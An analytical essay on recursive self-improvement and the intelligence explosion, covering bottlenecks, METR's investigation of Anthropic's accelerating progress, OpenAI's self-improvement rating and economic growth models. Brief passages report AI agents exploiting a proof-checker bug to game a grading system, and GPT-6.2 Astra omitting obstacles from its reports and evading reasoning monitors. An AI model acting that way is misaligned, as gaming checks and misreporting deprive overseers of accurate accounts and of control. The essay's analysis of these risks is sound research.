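Even with enough chips, each new improvement may take more work than the last. If r is below 1, this effect dominates. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library for neural networks, made a stronger claim in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), long before anyone had estimated r for AI. He argued that science advances only linearly even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, and that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate.

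Chollet supported this with a simulation using invented numbers. Researchers enter a field one after another, each with the same limited effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that offer the most impact. On average, the first achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He interpreted this as an exponential decline, but an exponential falls by a constant factor, and here the second drop is proportionally much smaller than the first.

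In Chollet's model of a self-improving AI, each discovery adds knowledge that speeds up later work, but adds less than the one before by a fixed factor, so the total approaches a limit. The AI's speed then levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress fades towards zero. This result follows from the assumption that there is only so much to discover about intelligence. Chollet allowed that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. His model therefore implies that the growth must end, as Ord and Forethought also expect, but not that it must end before an explosion.

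His point about resources is harder to dismiss. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Training that many people takes years. But the additional AI researchers would increase only the amount of thinking, because they would still have to share the same chips for their experiments.

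Chollet broadened his argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts inevitably hold it back. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He argued that intelligent agents work around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy keeps growing exponentially instead of having been halted centuries ago by a shortage of something like wheat. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go and within three days surpassed everything people knew about the game.

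AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to the claim that no single machine can outdo the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation. But it does little to answer the objection about bottlenecks, because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate and score its own games without waiting for anything else. Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would slow progress, and guessed that AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, which is not far from the 32 in the table for σ = 1. That would still be an explosion, but he offered no measurement to support his guess. Chollet's description of AI systems as specialised in "extremely narrow tasks" has become much less accurate since general-purpose language models appeared.

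### Work that takes a fixed time

Some steps in AI development may take just as long however many researchers there are. Suppose a new AI system takes ten months to develop, and two of those months cannot be shortened. If AI does the rest of the work ten times as fast, development takes 2.8 months. If it does the rest instantly, development still takes two months, so AI can make the process at most five times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

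The time that training runs take is the obvious thing that could slow the feedback. Forethought hopes that runs will get shorter. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could also keep improving one model after its main training run, though they don't know how much improvement this would allow.

Experiments also take time. Ho and Whitfill note that the standard economic model of research does not limit how much work can happen in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress instantly. In reality, even infinitely many of the best researchers could not do that in five minutes, because they would have to wait for results and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Yudkowsky expected faster researchers to choose smaller and quicker experiments. If they do, the severity of the time bottleneck, like that of the computing bottleneck, depends on whether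 results from small experiments hold at large scale, which is uncertain.

### Data and feedback

Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Developers already have a partial substitute in mathematics and coding, where a model can learn from its own successful attempts.

Genewein and colleagues point out that simply training a model on its own output repeatedly can make it stagnate or get worse. But a model can use extra computing power to search for better answers than it would give immediately, and developers can train the next model on those answers. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go this way. Where a computer can check the answers, a shortage of human writing therefore seems more likely to slow the feedback than to stop it.

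Checking is the harder problem because a system under strong pressure to score well may find mistakes in the scoring instead of improving at the task. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats.

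Mathematical proofs are among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to check. Judging whether a research plan is promising, or whether a new model is more generally intelligent, is much less exact. In a self-improvement loop, a grading error could count as progress and shape the next system. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. AI systems could write new tests and watch each other for cheating, but nobody yet knows how to grade general ability reliably beyond the human level.

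Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may have come from better data. Ho and Whitfill say such a finding could make them think a software-driven explosion is less likely. It wouldn't rule one out, because AI systems could also filter data, write more varied problems and build better training environments.

### Research judgement

Choosing which experiments to run and interpreting ambiguous results may be slower to automate than writing code. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it once completed only rarely, while the software systems around it still face largely the same constraints. The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days, but that AI systems sometimes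 predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed.

If people must still do 20 per cent of the work at their old speed, the fivefold limit applies again. But this share can shrink, and at 2 per cent the limit would be fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model in which better technology both increases the research that each chip can do and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The remaining human tasks hold back the rest, so the pace of research depends partly on how quickly that share falls. The model does not consider whether limits on computing power for training or experiments could prevent an explosion, so it cannot show on its own whether one would happen.

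Genewein and colleagues discuss a more fundamental limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, and might be unable to form new ones. As a thought experiment, they suggest that a model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If they are right, AI would have to discover concepts by observing and testing the physical world, and could do so only as fast as its experiments ran. That would slow physics or biology more than AI research, where most experiments are computer programs. Large groups of AI systems might also achieve far more than any one member, even if each stayed near human level.

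### Prevention or delay

A bottleneck prevents an intelligence explosion only if it keeps the speed-up small or makes it fade early. A σ of about 0.5 would do that, as would humans still having to do a fifth of the work, or grading that fails once AI outperforms its human judges. An r below 1 would make progress slow down again after an initial burst. A shortage of human-written data would probably only delay the explosion, as would long training runs if they take up a small enough part of each generation. A σ slightly below 1 would cap the speed-up, but at a cap of 32-fold, a year of today's progress would take about eleven days.

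People could also slow AI development deliberately, whatever the value of σ. Genewein and colleagues list regulation and public backlash among the obstacles, but think economic and military competition might override them.

The most useful observation would come from a company that greatly increased its AI research labour while holding computing power for experiments constant. If labour and computing power have equal weights, ten times the labour would multiply research output by 1.8 if σ were 0.5 and by 3.2 if it were 1, a large enough difference for a careful experiment to detect. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would replace the fixed one-third that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

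A milder bottleneck would be much harder to find. With ten times the labour, a σ of 0.833 gives 2.8 times the output, which would be easy to mistake for 3.2 in noisy data. The gap becomes obvious at a thousand times the labour, but by then research would already be moving either 10 or 32 times as fast as before.

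## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Nobody has been able to isolate the effect of extra AI labour, because AI companies buy chips, hire people and change their methods at the same time. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from counts of code produced, staff surveys, a randomised trial and, since November 2026, an outside investigation of one company.

These sources measure different kinds of speed. A programmer may finish a task in half the time and then wait as long as before for a training run, so the company's research does not move twice as fast. Research can also move twice as fast while models improve at the old rate, if the remaining problems have become twice as hard. An intelligence explosion depends on how fast models improve, which is the hardest of these speeds to attribute to AI.

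### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that Claude, the company's family of models, had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May. Before February 2025, the share had been in the low single digits. This share is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up development. If an engineer spent one hour a day typing code, a model that typed all of it would save only that hour.

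Anthropic also found that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did on average from 2021 to 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Engineers may also write programs that they once would have thought not worth the trouble.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models), used standard economic models to estimate what the eightfold figure implies for research. He assumed that a line of code was still as useful as before 2025. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

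A simplified calculation shows how sensitive such results are to the share of new code that is useful. Suppose research depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, with σ at 1 and a weight of one-third on code. Eight times as much code then doubles research output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of the new lines are padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and research output rises by a factor of 1.6. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

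In September Anthropic published a different measure, its R&D Automation Index. By this index, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, the index doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger.

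Anthropic estimated a much smaller speedup than its code count might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

### Asking the people who use it

Anthropic's earlier Risk Report, from February 2026, drew on a staff survey and concluded that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May, found the survey weak, and recommended a bigger sample, different framing and finer answer options. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, the model in question. That evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model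 had automated any key area of research.

Surveys can be wrong about even the direction of an effect. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The developers believed the tools had made them faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they used AI.

That result is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded from newer data that AI tools probably speed developers up, but that the trial method had become unreliable. In an update the same month, METR (2026) explained that developers had started withholding tasks from the trials that they did not want to do without AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

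Holding tasks back from a trial can hide a large gain from AI. A developer might have ten equally long tasks, five that AI can do in half the time and five that it can't help with. If the developer enters only the second five, to avoid having to do any of the others by hand, the trial will show no gain, even though AI would have cut the total time by a quarter. METR proposed shorter and more intense experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that developers would follow the rules. It also wanted to use records of how people write software outside experiments.

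METR's *Featured Research* describes its survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers were that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been. METR (2026) asked one question about speed and three about value, because the two can differ. For example, someone who uses AI to quickly build an attractive chart that nobody needed has added little value. Respondents expected the gain to grow, but METR doubts that the current gain is as large as they reported.

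Anthropic's employees have given far higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that staff using the company's most capable internal model thought, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier, when they were using the model Claude Mythos 5. The estimates came partly from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called such polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity gain does not translate into an equal gain for the company.

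### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR saw those polls during a much larger investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was about to stop it. They published their findings on 5 November.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter article by thezvi, quotes at length METR's list of what it saw. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, computing power used for training, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

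The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. Chan and Huamani quote METR's comparison of progress in the past year with progress from October 2023 to October 2025 in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

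METR bases its overall judgement on more than the index. It thinks that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. This range is wider at both ends than the confidence interval, which allows for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index is a poor guide to what the models can do.

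Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from models that outsiders cannot use. The Indian Express lists three, identified to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. According to thezvi, someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise improved at the old rate, which would not amount to a lasting acceleration.

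METR did not expect this result. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, METR thought a clear acceleration would be surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to make up for both. thezvi writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

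### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's training compute kept growing and improving its models, but it contributed no more to the pace than before. Progress from other sources must therefore have sped up by more than the overall pace did. For example, if growth in training compute and better software had each supplied half of the old pace, software progress would have had to triple for the total to double.

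According to Infobae, METR guesses, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. That share covers only the increase in pace, not all progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would therefore be making the company about 1.7 times as fast. The same 80 per cent share gives about 1.2 times at the bottom of METR's range and 2.1 times at the top. These figures slightly understate AI's effect because the old pace already included some AI help. Still, the central figure of 1.7 is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet made it twice as fast.

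METR thinks that AI's share of the acceleration grew over time and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This weakens the simple explanation that AI sped up research, which led to better AI, which sped up research again, because at least the beginning of the acceleration seems to have had a different cause.

The staff's twelvefold estimate can be consistent with a doubled pace. If AI made a little over half of all research work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, research overall would go twice as fast. Limited computing power could produce the same gap. With equal weights on labour and computing power, twelve times the labour with the same computing power doubles output when σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is about 0.55. But this calculation is a poor way to estimate σ, because it treats a Slack poll as a measurement of labour and ignores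 any chips Anthropic added during the year.

### Rival explanations

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after the release of Mythos, Todd had already suggested three possible reasons for a jump in Anthropic's scores. The company had lagged behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index and might have caught up. It might also have used an unusual amount of computing power for one training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large. Finally, models might be learning general skills for working as agents, which would make scores on agent benchmarks rise ever faster. Todd did not think AI was making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast.

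METR's data are strong evidence against the idea that computing power caused a whole year's acceleration, but much weaker evidence against the idea that Anthropic was catching up. METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons it might be overstating the change. If Anthropic's normal rate had been 30 per cent higher than the one METR used for comparison, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.5.

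thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, pointed out later in November that Epoch AI's own index now puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about level with OpenAI's best model, after a period in which Anthropic trailed. That gives the two accounts different predictions. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should fall back now that it has drawn level. If AI is doing most of the work, it should stay high or rise.

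New training methods are another possible explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. In April it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, rather than to AI doing research. But OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, well inside METR's comparison period. Reasoning models would therefore have raised the old pace as well as the new one, so their arrival cannot easily explain a doubling after October 2025. Later improvements to the method could explain part of it.

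The choice of tasks may matter even more. The AECI uses well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Developers can also train models most easily on such tasks, because they give a clear signal of success. METR says it is even less sure about progress on messier work, which could be slower. It also says it might be understating the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

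### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether its own conclusions depended on that material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's conclusions did depend on the removed material, so readers have to trust its judgement more than METR would like.

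Readers with the full text might not agree either. METR says much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreement within METR's team. The German translation specifies that most, not all, of the project's staff believe in the doubling.

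METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in how fast its progress appeared. A published finding of rapid progress could attract investors, but also regulators.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried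 about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping methods secret. It is less persuasive as a reason to withhold totals, such as how much of the acceleration came from each kind of improvement, although a rival might learn where to look even from a total.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. That policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, based on her reading of the report and the policy.

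On the same day, METR also published a review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR has now checked both the company's safety argument and some of the data behind it. No other developer has given METR access to its research records for a comparable published study, so the finding of a doubling applies to only one company.

### Bottlenecks that have not appeared

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident that its current view is right.

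*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats three uses of chips as possible bottlenecks. METR's published list leaves out one of them, running the AI researchers themselves, although METR did see how much Anthropic spent on its agents. If staff want ever more agents, the chips needed to run them could become the tightest limit.

The finding makes the severe bottlenecks less likely but does not rule them out. If σ were 0.5 and computing power had two-thirds of the weight, unlimited labour could speed up progress by at most 50 per cent. The non-computing part of Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up by more than that. But the limit applies only while the stock of chips is fixed, and Anthropic's was growing. A company can double its pace while its labour and computing power are both growing, and still reach the limit when one of them stops.

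### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI has released no comparable measurement of its own pace, but in November it judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted by thezvi. The threshold comes from the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's system for handling dangerous capabilities, which also covers biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because models that speed up AI research could also make human control harder. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at that level. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model released with it, does not meet the threshold.

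The documentation describes five tests. In the two that belong to an initial stage, the model must diagnose failed experiments at OpenAI from their code and logs, and write a small program that performs a calculation faster than an existing version on an OpenAI chip, with the same result. In the other three, it must shorten the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and computing power, and build a machine-learning system from competition data. thezvi noticed a very large jump on the test of shorter training, and lower scores than before on some others. He thought the tests gave an incomplete picture, but a good enough one when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

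All five tests have a clear goal, and four of them include a number to improve. They measure the kind of well-specified tasks that METR's finding covers, and provide little evidence about whether a model can decide what to research. The rating also doesn't measure how much a model speeds up research. A model could pass every test and make OpenAI's research only slightly faster if engineers had never spent much of their time on such work.

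Falling costs may matter as much as the rating. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific computing work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI cut its prices by only 20 per cent, so most of the saving must come from using fewer tokens. If token use fell as much in AI research, the same chips could do the work of more than twice as many AI researchers. This is the feedback in Forethought's argument. However, the test results are OpenAI's own, and the test did not cover AI research.

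The gains from GPT-6.2 Astra may be harder to use than they look, because people have to check its work, which uses up some of the time it saves. When reporting on its work, the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out obstacles it had met, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI warns that a model could give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and that such errors might survive review and affect later models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before OpenAI used Astra more widely inside the company, it improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central monitor, called Control Room, that can stop a model's work.

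### Assistants rather than researchers

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, rather than by working entirely on its own. McCandlish took METR to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Shadow evaluations directly test how well AI agents work autonomously. The agents receive the question behind a paper that human researchers have written, do the research and write their own paper, which those researchers then judge. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two such evaluations. The agents handled the engineering, but the human researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

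Two papers are a tiny sample, and the agents used older models than Anthropic's staff had by October. Authors may also judge a machine's attempt at their own question harshly. But the result does not conflict with METR's. A company can move much faster because AI writes the code and runs the experiments, while people still choose the questions and interpret the results. If that is how Anthropic doubled its pace, further gains will depend on how much of the remaining human work AI can take over, which the November findings do not settle.

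### Why a doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining one

In the loose sense, recursive self-improvement has clearly begun. The Indian Express defines it more strictly, as a system designing and developing its successor with no human help, and nothing METR reports comes close to that. For an explosion, the important question is an intermediate one, whether the acceleration would continue if companies stopped adding people and chips.

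Software progress has depended heavily on increases in research input. By Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, research input had to grow about 3.2-fold a year to keep software progress at a steady pace.

The table shows how the pace of software progress would change if AI doubled the effective research input overnight and then never became more useful. It uses the earlier formula A = K^r and OpenAI's rate of growth in research input. A value of 1 is the pace before the doubling.

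| Months after the doubling | Pace if staff and chips keep growing | Pace if staff and chips stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 24 | 1.05 | 0.35 |

In both cases the boost fades, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. If staff and chips stop growing, the pace of research drops below its level before the boost in just over five months.

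Anthropic's acceleration is the best sign so far that the feedback is real. Its models improved at about 1.9 times the old rate over a whole year, which does not look like the result of a single boost of this kind. On the same assumptions, holding a doubled pace for a year takes twice the usual research input at the start and 6.4 times by the end. If Anthropic's ideas get harder to find about as fast as OpenAI's did, something must have kept adding to its research input, and the obvious candidate is AI models that improved during the year.

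The feedback from AI still comes on top of growing supplies of staff and chips. To keep up the doubled pace without new staff or chips, AI alone would have to make research input grow about tenfold a year. Part of that growth could come from running more copies of more efficient models, but those copies would have to do the work that people now do, including the part where AI was judged to fall short in the shadow evaluations.

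The technologist Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an explosion. If he based that estimate on the old pace of progress, the speedup in METR's report would narrow the gap but not close it. Assuming the loop strengthens in proportion to the pace, it would still have to be 2.5 to 5 times stronger after a doubling of the pace, or about 1.7 to 3.3 times stronger after a tripling, the top of METR's range. If his estimate already allowed for the faster progress of 2026, the loop would still have to be five to ten times stronger.

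## Would faster AI research suddenly transform the economy?

If the feedback did become strong enough for AI companies to make ten years of software progress in one, everyone else would soon have much better models, but they wouldn't necessarily produce much more. Output rises when firms use a model for something people pay for. Science advances when somebody tests a model's ideas, and daily life changes when people change their habits. Economists disagree about how long these steps take and how many of them AI could perform itself.

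The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time. Anyone who predicts a sudden change has to explain why AI would affect growth differently.

### Output that buys more workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked in *Explosive growth from AI automation* whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, roughly as the Industrial Revolution did for the world economy. A tenfold increase would raise US growth to about 20 per cent a year, doubling output in under four years.

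Erdil and Besiroglu start from returns to scale: twice as many workers with twice as many machines should make about twice as much. But a larger workforce also includes more inventors, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles. In rich countries, this doesn't make growth keep accelerating, because extra output doesn't lead to more people. It could lead to more AI workers, however, since firms can spend the proceeds on chips. Erdil and Besiroglu add that an AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that automating many tasks within a few years would itself raise output steeply.

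Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this kind of automation in 2017. According to the summary of their work in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, though bottlenecks may prevent it.

Figures from Jones and Tonetti's model illustrate why full automation matters. The economy invests 20 per cent of its output each year, its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 per cent of that capital wears out annually. Investment therefore adds 8 per cent to the capital stock each year, leaving growth of 3 per cent after wear. While machines still need people, 3 per cent more machines alone raise output by less than 3 per cent. If machines could do everything, output would grow as fast as the stock of machines, even without new technology. If better technology then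 doubled what each machine produced, the stock would grow by 11 per cent a year, and after another doubling by 27 per cent. Higher output also pays for more research. If each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, output follows a finite-time curve, rising without limit as it approaches a particular date.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth, but that nobody should be highly confident of it either. Land, energy and capital may be hard to accumulate quickly, and the economic value of superhuman abilities is uncertain.

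### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, makes a claim about technology rather than output. It argues that AI will probably drive a hundred years of technological progress, at the pace of the past century, in less than ten. The calculation has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and running a model of given ability becomes about ten times cheaper, so the effective number of AI researchers grows about 25-fold.
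2. At some point, probably within two decades, AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. The decade in question starts then.
3. In the cautious scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year.
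4. Allowing for diminishing returns to research, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. The paper rounds this up to 1,000 and multiplies by ten because equipment and experiments will be scarce.

Even the cautious scenario supplies a thousand times more than the required 10,000-fold increase. (The paper also calls this growth "ten billion-fold", but its own table multiplies out to ten million.)

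The allowance for experiments is the weakest step. Multiplying by ten assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, but if the elasticity of substitution between them is well below 1, even unlimited thinking might not be enough. The paper argues that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data, and run simulations. It also notes that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could provide the century's worth of progress even if medicine did not advance.

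That reply may save the claim about technology, but it weakens the claim's connection to living standards. If the American economy went through a century of its usual growth in ten years, it would grow by about 22 per cent a year. A century's worth of theorems would not produce that growth unless firms found a use for them.

Rapid growth in output would also require machines. The paper predicts an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots, but it compares the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. People would have to help build the first good robots, so the paper predicts a relatively gradual start.

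People and institutions would not speed up with the technology. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper also compares the situation to one where technology keeps its old pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Nordhaus's search for warning signs

If an explosion were close, economic statistics might show it. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Nordhaus (2015) looked for such evidence in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. He defined the singularity as the point after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing spread through the economy. He thought the key question was how easily information can replace conventional inputs.

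Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of his simulations. The number of workers is fixed, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital gradually replaces labour, capital's share of income rises, and growth accelerates, even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

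Nordhaus derived six predictions from this theory, and the data pointed in the opposite direction for four of them. For example, productivity growth should have been accelerating, but it was slowing. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, he concluded that the singularity would not come before 2100.

Jones's figure of 2 per cent implies that the long-run growth rate still shows no break. Capital's share of income has changed more. In Nordhaus's theory, it approaches 100 per cent as the singularity nears. Jones and Tonetti put it at 35 per cent in 1950, 33 per cent in both 1975 and 2000, and 42 per cent in 2023. The rise since 2000 is in the predicted direction, but at that rate capital would not receive all income until about 2170.

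However, extrapolating in a straight line is a poor way to predict a process that is supposed to accelerate. These tests can detect an explosion that builds up slowly across the whole economy, but they would miss one that began inside a few AI companies, because those companies produce only a small part of total output.

### Weak links

Nordhaus's simulation depends on an elasticity above 1. Jones and Tonetti think the relevant value is well below 1, because production consists of many tasks that all have to go right. Jones gives the example of computers, which can invert a matrix almost instantly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. As a result, people are not 100 million times as productive as they were in the 1970s, even though they have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks.

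Jones and Tonetti treat each task as something that either people or machines can do. Their σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, and they set it at 0.3. Suppose AI performs some set of tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share s of gross domestic product (GDP). If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives the result for three sets of tasks.

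| σ between tasks | All software (2% of GDP) | All cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | Tasks worth 95% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.3, infinitely good AI for every cognitive job would make the economy only about a fifth larger. This is probably too low even on Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, because the formula assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over stays idle. Cognitive work is half of all labour in their example. If those workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 per cent, which is still far from explosive growth.

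Growth over decades depends on how fast the weak links disappear. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87 per cent of its later productivity growth.

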